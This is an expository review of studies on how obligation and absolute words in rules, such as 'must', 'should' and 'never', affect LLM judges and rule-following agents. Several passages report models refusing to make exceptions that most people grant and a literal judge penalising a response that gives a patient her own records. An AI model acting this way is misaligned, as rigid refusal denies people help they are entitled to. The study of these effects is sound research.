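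They read the judges' probabilities for "A" and "B" and fitted a model of the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

log-odds that judge j prefers A on pair i under condition c = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + error

Here qᵢ is the panel's shared preference between the two responses, aⱼ is how strongly judge j follows it, and bⱼ is that judge's general lean towards A. Under condition c, δ_c is the shift that all judges share, and κⱼ_c is the extra shift for judge j. The label "A" stays with the same response when the display order changes.

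This would be a good basis for measuring the effect of strict wording, but Ba and colleagues wanted to flag panel verdicts that were likely to be wrong, so they combined the shifts from all the altered conditions, including order swaps, into one part of a risk score. They don't report the effect of the strict instruction alone. Even the value of δ_c would not show whether strict wording favours the more compliant response, because δ_c measures a shift towards whichever response was labelled A, and the more compliant response is sometimes A and sometimes B. If strict wording pushed every judge towards the compliant response, the shifts would largely cancel out in δ_c.

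The strict instruction also changed the content of the criterion, because it told the judge that a response with a material error "should lose". If both responses contain one, the instruction gives the judge no way to choose between them, as with a privacy clause that both responses fail.

### Criteria that predict their own verdicts

A judge's verdict should depend on the response it reads. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict the verdict without the response. They started from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote about 43,000 pass-or-fail criteria. Four models answered the conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, judged each answer against each criterion. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the criterion's text alone.

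Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Random guessing would give 0.5. Criteria that the judge marked as failed were longer on average and more often contained "not", "fail" and "should".

The association between "should" and failing verdicts does not show that the word makes a judge stricter, and Bagaria and colleagues make no causal claim. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. More answers will fail a criterion that demands an exact starting dose than one that asks for general advice, and a classifier can learn this pattern even if the judge is working properly. If clinicians tend to use "should" in demanding criteria, the word will correlate with failing verdicts even if it has no effect on the judge.

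In follow-up tests, they had another model reverse the meaning of a criterion and kept the answer the same, so that a pass should have become a fail and vice versa. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Google's Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Meta's Llama. For Gemma's answers, the judge failed the response under both the original criterion and its opposite 82.4% of the time. Some of the reversals may not have been true opposites, since an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". Even so, a judge that fails answers this often could give the same verdicts for "must" and "should" because it is hardly using the criterion at all. Researchers testing clause strength therefore need to show that their judges' verdicts depend on what a clause requires before they can draw conclusions from verdicts that stay the same when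 only the strength of the wording changes.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

Some judges are harsher than others under the same criteria. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this using methods that examination boards apply to human markers. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination at least three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and the most lenient model differed by 219 points on average. Yet all twelve models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of the essays matches people's, so it doesn't change if the judge takes 200 points off every essay.

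Severity also changed between versions of a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, including successive versions of Claude Sonnet, and the average score differed within every pair, by up to 133 points. The provider withdrew one version partway through the study. All the models ran on one commercial platform, so a shift could come from how the platform served a model or from the model itself.

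A developer who changes "should" to "must" in a clause in the same month as a judge upgrade could easily mistake the effect of the upgrade for the effect of the wording. Running the prompt more often would not help, because repetition makes a biased score more consistent but not more accurate. In the essay study, calibrating a judge against human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove.

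Rewording also affected severity. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring guide, the judges' ranking from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably on a separate set of English essays (0.56). Rewording a clause may therefore change which judge is strictest.

How much this matters depends on the format of the verdict. Suppose a lenient judge scores two responses at 640 and 560, and a harsher judge scores each 219 points lower, at 421 and 341. With a pass mark of 500, both responses pass with the lenient judge and fail with the harsh one. A system that uses the scores directly would also record a large drop in quality. But both judges prefer the same response by 80 points, so they would produce the same preference label.

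If "must" lowers a judge's score for every response by the same amount, scores and pass rates will fall but preference labels won't change. The labels change only if "must" lowers one response's score more than the other's. With the note to the building manager, for example, "must" might lower the score of the response with the neighbour's full name and flat number much more than that of the response with a first name. So a large effect of strict wording on pass rates, such as the one in the strict-to-lenient test, doesn't show that preference labels would change as much.

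### Measuring the effect on preference labels

None of these five studies varies only the strength of a constitution clause and measures the resulting preference labels. Weng and colleagues come closest, but their judges gave safe-or-unsafe verdicts, and "should avoid" differs from "must not" in its verb as well as its obligation word. Park, Lee and Choi isolated obligation words, but only in single sentences. Together, the studies provide the methods for a direct test.

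The test would start with pairs of wordings that differ in one word, such as "the assistant must not reveal a private individual's personal information" and "the assistant should not reveal a private individual's personal information". "Must never" and "should not" would make a poor pair, because "never" could cause any change in the verdict. Each version also needs a control of equal strength, such as one that replaces "reveal" with "disclose", and human readers should confirm that the control keeps the clause's scope, exceptions and threshold. Testing dozens of clauses on different subjects would guard against a result that holds only for privacy.

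Every pair of responses should go to the judge under every wording. In JudgeSense, each item appeared under only two of the five instructions for its task, so Bellibatlu and colleagues could not tell whether one instruction was more stable than another or had just been matched with easier items.

The judge would receive the whole clause in a comparison prompt, with each prompt repeated unchanged several times and the responses shown in both orders. An early version of JudgeSense used only one order, with the correct response always first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked both accurate and perfectly consistent. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

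The cases should include easy and borderline ones, sorted by people before any judge sees them. A summary that includes the neighbour's phone number for no reason is an easy case, and the user's request for a number already in the thread is a borderline one. A stronger word is most likely to change the judge's choice in borderline cases. Easy cases show whether the judge applies the clause at all, but wording can change those verdicts too. For the four smaller judges that Weng and colleagues tested, clear cases made up between 18% and 43% of all verdicts that changed under rewrites that kept the meaning.

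Each case would run twice, once with the privacy clause alone and once with a helpfulness clause added, whose wording would stay the same in every case. As in the weighted-sum model, only a conflict in which helpfulness outweighs privacy can show whether "must" strengthened the privacy clause or just made the judge more confident.

The effect can be defined as a change in log-odds. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks the response the clause favours when that response appears first, and p₂ the probability when it appears second. For a wording w,

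L(w) = ½ · [log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))]

effect of strength = L("must not") − L("should not")

Averaging over both response orders cancels a constant bias towards the first or second position. Measuring the log-odds of the favoured response, rather than the response labelled A, avoids the cancellation in the model Ba and colleagues used.

This example uses invented figures for the request for the neighbour's number, where the clause favours Response B. Under "should not", the judge picks B with probability 0.80 when it appears first and 0.70 when it appears second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.85, which average 1.12. Under "must not", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.80, and the log-odds of 1.99 and 1.39 average 1.69. The effect of strength is 1.69 − 1.12 = 0.57, which multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 1.8. All four probabilities are above 0.5, so the hard label is B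 throughout and does not show this effect. If the judge instead started at 43% for B, the same effect would raise the probability to 57% and change the hard label to B.

Whether 0.57 is large depends on the controls. If replacing "reveal" with "disclose" often moves the log-odds by half a point in either direction, a single result of 0.57 is weak evidence that "must" has an effect. Over many clauses, though, the shifts from neutral synonyms should average out near zero, while a real effect of "must" would keep moving the log-odds in the same direction.

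Judges that reason in writing before they answer give near-certain probabilities, which make the log-odds huge and unstable. The researcher can instead run each prompt many times and calculate the log-odds from the number of times the judge chooses each response, adding a half to each count so that a unanimous result doesn't make the log-odds infinite. The researcher could also show the judge each response separately and ask for a pass or fail, to see whether "must" makes the judge harsher without changing which response it prefers.

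The experiment should cover several versions of each judge from several developers. It should run all the wordings within the same few days and repeat a fixed set of cases at the start and end to detect unannounced updates. Weng and colleagues calculated that, against a background rate of 5%, detecting a rise of five percentage points in changed verdicts takes about 185 cases per judge, and detecting a rise of three points takes about 477. Their results for "should avoid" ranged from −2.5 to 6.1 points, so a study that looked only at hard labels would probably need several hundred cases per judge.

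## Obligation words: must, ought to, should

In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (June 2025), the closest existing experiment on obligation words, Park and colleagues tested whether a word such as "must" leads language models to identify an obligation where people would find none. They asked the models whether individual sentences expressed an obligation, but did not have them judge responses.

### One sentence, with and without the word

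Park and colleagues drew most of their sentences from two existing collections. In the first, a speaker states a role and then an action that belongs to it, such as a laboratory technician keeping samples sealed until testing. The researchers counted these as obligations because the role implies a duty. The second contains everyday remarks such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run", which they counted as expressing no obligation.

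They used GPT-4 to write versions with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". For example, the technician "should" keep the samples sealed, and the parent "ought to" add the protein powder. They report 445 sentences per collection, although their appendix gives figures between 440 and 450.

Park and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models to decide whether each sentence was "deontic", the linguists' term for language about duty and permission, and answer 1 or 0. All seven models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. For six of the seven, the table gives the percentage of sentences each labelled as obligations.

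| Model | Everyday, no obligation word | Everyday, with word | Everyday, with word and "not" | Duty, no obligation word | Duty, with word | Duty, with word and "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 98 | 98 | 6 | 99 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 96 | 97 | 23 | 99 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 86 | 87 | 6 | 93 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 54 | 59 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 89 | 69 | 90 | 100 | 86 |
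| Qwen2 7B | 2 | 88 | 92 | 39 | 97 | 82 |

Without an obligation word, the models almost never found an obligation in the everyday sentences. With one, five of the six found it in at least 86% of them. (The paper's abstract puts the figure at over 90%, which only the two GPT models reached in these results.)

Averaged over models, "must" led to a positive answer for 86% of everyday sentences, "ought to" for 83%, "should" for 79% and "have to" for 64%. Choosing "must" over "should" made a difference of seven points, compared with more than sixty for adding any obligation word at all. "Have to" came last even though linguists class it with "must" as a strong necessity modal.

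The negated forms matter because many clauses are prohibitions. On everyday sentences, "must not" and its relatives had about the same effect as the positive forms, except with Gemma, whose figure fell by 20 points. On duty sentences, negation lowered the figure by 10 to 23 points for every model except the smaller Llama, probably because it turns a familiar duty into a strange one, such as a technician who must not keep samples sealed. If so, the models were responding partly to what the sentence required and not only to the obligation word.

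### People respond to the word as well

Park and colleagues also asked 100 university-educated people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the context of a sentence implied an obligation. Each person read five sentences, both with and without "must". On everyday sentences, the word raised the average rating from 1.90 to 3.33. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 0.10 and 4.90.

The gap ran the other way for duty sentences with no obligation word. People gave these an average of 3.11, presumably because they know what a technician's job involves, while GPT-4o gave them 0.30. With an obligation word, the averages were much closer, at 4.17 for people and 4.95 for GPT-4o. So GPT-4o relied on the word more than people did, both to find an obligation and to rule one out.

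But the reported figures exaggerate the difference. Participants couldn't give a score below 1, whereas the comparison puts GPT-4o on a scale that starts at 0, so its 0.10 is lower than any score a person could give. As a share of the available range, "must" raised people's scores on everyday sentences from 23% to 58%, and obligation words raised GPT-4o's scores from 2% to 98%.

GPT-4o's averages are also exactly five times its yes-or-no results in the table above (5 × 0.98 = 4.90, and so on for the other three). This suggests that the researchers converted its yes-or-no answers into scores and never had it rate sentences on the scale. With this conversion, a model that leaned slightly towards "yes" on every sentence would score 5 out of 5, while a person with the same slight lean would probably answer 3 or 4.

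The format can't explain the whole gap, though. People's ratings of everyday sentences with "must" averaged 3.33 with a reported variance of 1.84, which is possible only if at least 16% of the ratings fell below the midpoint. If those participants had been forced to choose, many would presumably have answered "no", but GPT-4o did so for only 2% of sentences.

People rated only "must", so their ratings can't show whether they distinguish it from "should" more sharply than models do. An appendix ranks all four words for humans, but that ranking appears to come from the linguistic literature.

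### A wrong answer, or an answer to a different question

One of the everyday sentences is "I must play with the boy's cars." It presents playing with toy cars as a duty, though nobody would think the speaker really has one. A model that calls the sentence deontic may simply be describing its grammar correctly.

Park and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by distinguishing a keyword effect, in which obligation words make both people and models more likely to find an obligation, from a keyword bias, in which a model finds one that isn't there. The distinction depends on what counts as an obligation. For example, they interpret "I must happily attend the pride parade" as expressing enthusiasm, so they count it as a mistake if a model finds an obligation there. Someone who took "deontic" to describe the form of the sentence would count the model's answer as correct.

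Engineers who write specifications have a rule that supports the researchers' stricter view. *ReqSeek* (2026), which describes a system for finding requirements in technical documents, follows the international standard ISO 29148. Under that standard, a sentence with "shall" or "should" is a requirement only if it also states something that the system has to do and that someone can verify. The models, however, had no instruction to apply this professional convention or anything like it. Their prompt mentioned "context and semantic meaning", which suggests looking for real duties, but it also used a technical term that many linguists apply to the words themselves.

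Park and colleagues tried two other versions of the question. Replacing "deontic" with "an obligation" did not change the overall pattern. When a stricter version asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Korean model ExaOne found almost no obligations in the everyday sentences, with or without an obligation word. The other models still gave positive answers more often when the word was present.

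The word "must" therefore did not force a positive answer from GPT-4o. When asked the stricter question, the model could tell that "I must play with the boy's cars" imposes no universal requirement. But that question can't settle whether the original answers were wrong, because it also rules out real duties that have exceptions. A nurse must give a patient the prescribed medicine, for example, but not if the patient has just had an allergic reaction to it.

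People read the same kind of sentence and reacted less strongly, which is evidence against the purely grammatical explanation. However, they were asked whether the *context* implied an obligation, and they never saw the word "deontic". The most defensible conclusion is that some models overreact to obligation words, and that the size of GPT-4o's overreaction is uncertain because it answered a different question in a different format.

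Some of the sentence pairs also differed in more than the obligation word. In another collection of moral dilemmas, one speaker sees his son smoking cannabis in a park. The plain version is "I drive by and pretend I did not see it", but the version with the obligation word is "I must not drive by and pretend I did not see it", which recommends the opposite. A model could reasonably treat the two differently without being biased towards "must".

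### Examples that define the task

Park and colleagues reduced the effect by adding four labelled examples to the prompt, two that expressed an obligation and two that did not, and asking the model to explain its reasoning. For everyday sentences, one positive example was "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory", and one negative example was "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!" Both contain an obligation word, so the word alone can't explain why they are labelled differently.

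Averaged over six models, the share of everyday sentences labelled as obligations fell from 88% to 41% with the four examples alone, and to 28% with the examples and reasoning together. The share for duty sentences stayed at 95%. The results varied a lot between models. Gemma's share for everyday sentences fell from 98% to 12%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 84% to 51%. GPT-4o's fell from 62% to 8%, but its starting figure is 98% in the earlier table and 100% in another of the paper's comparisons, so the size of its improvement depends on which baseline is right.

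The average also excludes ExaOne, which the remedy harmed more. With examples and reasoning, ExaOne detected an obligation in only 44% of duty sentences, down from 99%. Unbalanced examples could do even more harm, as when a single positive example with no negative one cut the smaller Llama's detection rate on duty sentences from 100% to 3%.

Reasoning prompts without examples were unreliable. Under three different reasoning prompts, GPT-4o-mini still labelled 94% to 99% of everyday sentences as obligations, and several open models gave so many unusable answers that the researchers excluded their results. This makes sense if the models' main problem was that they lacked the researchers' definition of an obligation. Careful reasoning from the grammatical definition can still lead a model to count every sentence with "must", whereas a few well-chosen examples show that the researchers meant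 a different definition.

The same approach could help a judge that misapplies a clause. If "must never reveal" leads it to penalise Response A for repeating a number the user supplied, the drafter could add that case as a worked example marked compliant, alongside a clear breach. Park and colleagues' results for unbalanced examples suggest testing the additions on cases the judge already handles correctly.

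### How often models write these words

Hart and colleagues found a gap between how often models and people use obligation words in their own writing, and it varies by word and genre. Across news-based narratives and answers to questions, "must" appeared 3.4 times per 10,000 words in the AI texts and 2.5 times in the human texts. The rates were 4.6 and 6.1 for "should", and 1.7 and 5.3 for "have to".

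The preference for "must" did not extend to fiction. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote stories from the same 150 prompts as human authors, both used "must" and most other obligation words less than the humans did. The human stories had 25.7 obligation words per 10,000 words, Claude's had 9.7 and GPT-4o's had 7.6. In a separate collection of personal advice and moral judgements, all eleven models used obligation words less than people did.

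Relative to people, models overuse "must", underuse "should" somewhat and underuse "have to" heavily. Hart and colleagues think the main cause is training data dominated by formal, edited prose, though they accept that later training to make models polite and measured may contribute. Park and colleagues found the same order for these words when they measured how often each led to a positive answer, so the way models use the words may be connected with the way they read them. A model that has mostly encountered "must" in regulations and "have to" in people's accounts of their day might well treat "must" as more binding.

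Three words are too few to establish that connection, and how often a model writes a word is a poor guide to how the model interprets that word. For example, models rarely write "thou shalt", but they probably still interpret it as a command. The counts also mix different meanings. Hart and colleagues count "must be a witch" in one human story as an expression of obligation, although it is a guess about a fact. The link therefore remains a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by giving a judge two versions of the privacy clause, one with "has to keep private" and the other with "must keep private", and comparing which responses it prefers under each.

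### From recognising an obligation to finding a breach

Unlike the models in Park and colleagues' main experiment, a feedback model rarely needs to work out whether a sentence expresses an obligation, because its prompt already presents the clause as a rule. It has to decide whether copying out the neighbour's phone number breaks that rule, or which of two responses follows it better. A model could classify both "must not reveal" and "should not reveal" as obligations and still apply them with different thresholds, or classify only one as an obligation and choose the same response under both.

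Even if the effect carried over completely, it would make little difference to the choice between "must" and "should". Suppose a judge picks the more private response with probability 0.9 when it treats the privacy clause as binding and 0.6 when it doesn't (both figures are invented). If q is the probability that it treats the clause as binding, then

p(B) = 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)

If we take q from the results for everyday sentences, it is 0.86 for "must" and 0.79 for "should". The corresponding values of p(B) are 0.858 and 0.837, a difference of about two percentage points. With no obligation word, q is about 0.02 and p(B) falls to 0.606.

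Some clauses are written as descriptions with no obligation word, such as "The assistant keeps private individuals' personal information private." GPT-4o found an obligation in only 6% of duty sentences phrased like this. A judge with the same tendency might treat the clause as background information, especially if other clauses in the list contain "must". The drafter can avoid the problem by adding an obligation word or by telling the judge that every item in the list is a rule.

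Park and colleagues' results may apply more directly to the conversation that the judge reads, because their everyday sentences were mostly first-person remarks, much like users' messages. If the user with the burst pipe writes "I must have her number tonight", a judge could take "must" as evidence of a real need and become more willing to accept Response A. The obligation word would then affect the preference label through the user's message rather than the clause. For some models, the effect of the word shrank in longer everyday sentences, so the rest of the conversation might weaken it.

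One part of the study resembles a conflict between clauses. Park and colleagues wrote 110 scenarios in which someone has an obligation and then a reason arises not to fulfil it. In one, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday but has to leave town that morning for a family emergency. The researchers asked whether the volunteer still had to keep the commitment, and compared versions with and without obligation words. The words made only small differences, and these had no consistent direction across models.

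This result is a reason not to assume that "must" gives a clause more weight. In these scenarios, the models apparently based their answers on the emergency and the promise. But a five-percentage-point shift would have changed only five or six of the 110 answers, so the test could easily have missed a small effect. It also compared wording with and without an obligation word, so it doesn't show whether "must" and "should" have different effects.

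The most relevant results on newer models come from Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed few verdicts when "should avoid" replaced "must not". The small effect was still probably real for some judges. It was 4.9 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.6). The interval for Gemini 3 Flash also excluded zero, but those for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not.

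These figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. In the researchers' example, the weaker clause also replaced "verified authorization" with "reasonable indication of authorization", which relaxes the condition for sharing information and could increase the effect. Human annotators also found no change in meaning in 30% of the rewrites that were meant to change the policy's strength or framing, so a judge that gave the same verdict in those cases may have been right.

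Swapping a strict policy for a lenient one had a much larger effect, but this doesn't show that "must" is powerful, because the policies also differed in their instructions for unclear cases. The strict policy contained "must not" and an instruction to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, while the lenient one contained an instruction to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Such an instruction can decide a case like the neighbour's number on its own.

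Studies of other tasks found similar results. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether models followed rules themselves. Compliance mostly held up under "should" and "expects", and dropped sharply only under more advisory verbs, and only for some models. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that describing an exam grader as strict, rigorous or fair changed its average error by only one or two points, far less than changing the sentences that set out its marking policy.

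*One Step at a Time* (2026) suggests that obligation words need to be accompanied by specific instructions. The researchers rewrote companies' procedures for AI agents using the capitalised key words from internet standards, such as MUST and SHOULD. In early experiments, adding the key words alone brought negligible improvement. They then specified which software tool to use at each step, the thresholds for each decision and what to do in unusual cases. On tasks from twelve business areas, this fuller rewrite raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate from 61% to 83%, although about four percentage points of the gain came from runs in which the agent did not properly carry out the procedure. For the privacy clause, the equivalent additions would be a definition of "reveal" and a rule for information the user has already supplied.

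## Absolute words: always, never and rules without exceptions

"Must" tells a reader how binding a clause is. "Always" and "never" add a claim about its scope, namely that it has no exceptions. In everyday English, a plain "must not" doesn't make that claim. A hotel notice that guests must not use the staff door doesn't stop them from escaping through it in a fire, and nobody would blame the manager for leaving fires out. "Must never" suggests that the manager thought about exceptions and rejected them. (Internet standards are different, because Bradner's capitalised MUST NOT is already absolute.)

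Drafters often write "never" without having considered every case the rule covers. People who write "the assistant must never reveal a private individual's personal information" are probably picturing a stranger who asks about someone else. But suppose a patient logs in to her clinic's website, passes its identity check and asks which address and phone number the clinic has for her. Response A tells her, and Response B declines for privacy reasons. Almost any drafter would prefer A, but A breaks the rule as written, because the patient is a private individual and her address and phone number are personal information.

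A literal judge applies the words and picks B. A purposive judge asks what the clause is for, decides that it keeps people's details from others, and picks A. Purposive judges aren't always the more lenient ones, though:

| Response | Literal judge | Purposive judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a stranger the patient's address | Breach | Breach |
| Gives the patient her own address | Breach | No breach |
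| Tells a stranger how to trace the patient's address in public records | No breach | Breach |
| Tells the patient when the clinic opens | No breach | No breach |

Judges that read the clause literally can also disagree with each other. If "reveal" means telling people something they don't know, then A complies with the letter of the clause too, because a patient who is only checking her records learns nothing new.

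"Never" makes the purposive reading harder to defend, because it seems to rule out unwritten exceptions. Let q be the probability that a judge treats the patient's request as an exception, and suppose it picks B with probability 0.1 if it does and 0.9 if it doesn't. Then

p(B) = 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)

In an example with invented figures, q is 0.7 under "must not" and 0.3 under "must never", so p(B) rises from 0.34 to 0.66 and the hard label changes from A to B. When a stranger asks for the patient's address, there is no exception to recognise, so q is 0 and p(B) is 0.9 under both wordings. An experiment that used only ordinary cases like this one would show no effect from "never", even if training with that wording taught the assistant to refuse people their own records.

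A drafter can keep "never" and still avoid this result by changing what it applies to: "The assistant must never reveal a private individual's personal information to anyone else." This wording gives neither judge a reason to pick B.

### Letter and purpose

Models can take a rule's purpose into account. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) ran five experiments on 13 models. One of the rules they used was "No Dogs Permitted", set by a restaurant owner who wanted to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer's well-trained guide dog breaks the letter of this rule but not its purpose, while a badly behaved pet monkey breaks only its purpose.

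In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the person in each case "broke the rule". Breaking the letter of the rule raised people's ratings by about 3 points and the models' ratings by between 2.6 and 4.2 points. Defeating the rule's purpose raised the models' ratings by between 1.7 and 3.2 points. Both also affected the ratings of four newer and smaller models, though the letter always had the larger effect. Their average ratings followed people's closely, with a median correlation of 0.91.

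The verdict in a case like the patient's can still depend on which model judges it. In a later experiment with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus found a breach in 89% to 98% of the cases that broke only the letter of a rule, while Gemini 1.5 Pro found one in 54% to 70%. The rates varied with whether the prompt mentioned time pressure or a delay. More reasoning made no detectable difference for most of the five recent models tested, but it made Claude Sonnet 5 slightly less literal. Breaking the letter of a rule raised that model's rate of "yes" answers by about 79 percentage points at low reasoning effort and 69 at high effort.

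In the first experiment, the spread of answers from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o was also about half that of people's answers. When the public is divided over whether a guide dog breaks the rule, a feedback model may give nearly the same verdict every time, so the disagreement won't appear in the labels.

Nunes and colleagues stated the purpose of each rule in the case descriptions, but constitutions often don't explain what a clause is for. They also didn't compare absolute rules with milder ones, so their results can't show whether "never" makes a model apply a rule more literally.

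*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested rules closer to those a feedback model receives. The researchers adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, rewrote each one to begin "Your response must", and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied. The models judged each response three times, once with no advice on interpretation, once told to read the rule narrowly, and once told to read it broadly. When the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, each model's unguided verdict matched the broad one more often than the narrow one.

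The researchers compare the broad reading to purposive interpretation in law, but the two can conflict in the patient's case. The clause covers her request if a judge reads "reveal" and "personal information" as broadly as possible, but not if the judge considers the clause's purpose. A judge that leans towards broad readings might therefore refuse her.

The judges still disagreed even though every rule started with "must". For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five judges dissented in more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement usually fell when He and colleagues gave all the judges the same interpretive strategy, although some strategies helped with only some rules. A developer who wants verdicts based on a rule's purpose could say so in the judge's prompt, since neither "must" nor "never" conveys that.

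### Absolute rules for models that act

Deciding whether someone broke a rule is different from deciding whether to break it. A person may agree that the guide dog breaks the restaurant's rule and still let it in. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 303 people and 13 models to decide whether to break a rule. In one scenario, a company accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that arrived torn. In another, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01.

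Most people made exceptions: 72.7% accepted the torn shirt and 92.3% bought the flour. The models usually refused, though Google's Gemini models were more flexible than the rest. People also considered how far a case departed from the rule. When a customer lived 15 miles outside a delivery area, 90.6% refused to deliver, but when the customer lived 0.01 miles outside it, 59.6% agreed. The models refused at almost the same rate whatever the distance. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

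The shirt policy didn't contain "always" or "never", yet most of the models applied it as if it had no exceptions. Adding "never" wouldn't remove any exceptions for these models, because they weren't making any. The word might still help them follow the rule more reliably, but two recent experiments give little support for that.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models 100 short questions and required answers of an exact length. They worded each requirement six ways and used a program to count the words in the answers. The table shows the results for eleven models, with an eight-word requirement as the example of each wording.

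| Instruction | Answers of the right length (%) |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" | 50.1 |
| "Answer using exactly eight words" | 49.5 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words" | 46.9 |
| "Never use more or fewer than eight words" | 40.8 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" | 39.0 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" | 28.9 |

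The "never" and "do not" versions are otherwise identical, so they show the effect of the absolute word better than any other comparison here. "Never" did 1.8 points better on average. Eight models followed it more often than "do not", two less often and one equally often. An advantage this small could easily be chance. Both versions did worse on average than the direct affirmative instruction, by 8.6 points for "never" and 10.4 for "do not", but not in every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right length more often with "never" (67.0%) than with the affirmative instruction (58.3%), while Mistral Small did so less often with "never" (9.3%) than with the affirmative instruction (24.7%).

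Compliance was 20.5 points lower with the weakest "avoid" version than with the affirmative instruction, but negative wording was probably not the main reason. Zhan and colleagues also tried a longer affirmative version with the number at the end: "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight." In the nine models used for this comparison, compliance was 54.9% with the original affirmative instruction, 36.7% with the longer one and 33.8% with the weakest "avoid" version. Length and word position may therefore explain much of the gap, though the longer version also replaced a direct command with the weaker "should", which may have contributed.

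The "avoid" wording isn't always the worst. In a separate test that required strictly formatted data, it had the highest success rate of three wordings, mainly because GPT-4o mini improved from 7% to 55%.

Five human annotators judged the affirmative instruction, the weakest "avoid" version and some related wordings, and almost always agreed that each required the exact length. An exact length also leaves no room for exceptions, so "never" couldn't change the scope of the requirement. The differences show how well models follow an instruction when its content stays the same.

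Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that coding agents had to follow throughout a task in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* AGENTS.md is a file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work. The researchers added the rule to the end of these files in 86 tasks from ten software projects. The rule required a short marker comment in every Python function that the agent added or changed, and a session counted as compliant only if all of those functions had one. The agents attempted each task three times under each of four wordings of the rule.

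| Style | Wording, shortened | Claude Opus 5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Add the comment to every function you add or modify | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 |
| Instruction with a reason | The same, because an audit system uses the comment | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 |
| Conditional | If you add or modify a function, add the comment | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 |
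| Prohibition | Never add or modify a function without the comment | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, complied in less than 1.5% of sessions under every wording. The difference between the direct instruction and "never" was seven points for Opus 5, which was not statistically significant, and 54 points for Sonnet 5, which clearly was. So a drafter can't assume that an absolute prohibition is the strongest wording for a rule, even for two models from the same developer.

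Tsuchida and colleagues caution that they used only one text for each style, so a difference between styles may come from the particular sentence. The "never" sentence is awkward because it turns a duty to add something into a ban on working without it, and the agent has to combine "never" with "without" to work out what to do. Real prohibitions such as "never commit credentials" are simpler, and so is the privacy clause.

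The direct instruction was also absolute, because it applied to "every" function, so the experiment compared two ways of stating a rule without exceptions. The affirmative one did better. The experiment didn't test a rule that allows exceptions, and neither experiment included a version with "always".

The conditional wording also covers the same functions as the direct instruction, so its lower compliance doesn't show that an exception such as "unless the user supplied it" would weaken a clause. The researchers suggest that agents overlook conditional policies because they first have to notice that the condition applies. This should be less of a problem for a judge, which is given both the clause and the finished response.

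### Prohibitions in a judge's prompt

Judges have less opportunity than agents to forget a rule, but they still have to process the negation in "never". None of the judging experiments described here changes "must not" to "must never" in a clause, so the evidence on this point is indirect.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most models answered affirmative prompts almost perfectly but were much less accurate on negated ones. Negation shifted the relative probabilities of the two answers in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), which tested ethical judgements, open-source models had to agree or disagree with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store." Counting disagreement with a "should NOT" statement as endorsement of the act, these models endorsed it 80% of the time under that wording,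 but only 29% of the time when the statement said "should". Commercial models endorsed the act much less often under the negated wording.

A changed answer doesn't always show that a model understood the negation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) distinguishes models that ignore a negation from those that change their position too readily because they tend to agree with the prompt.

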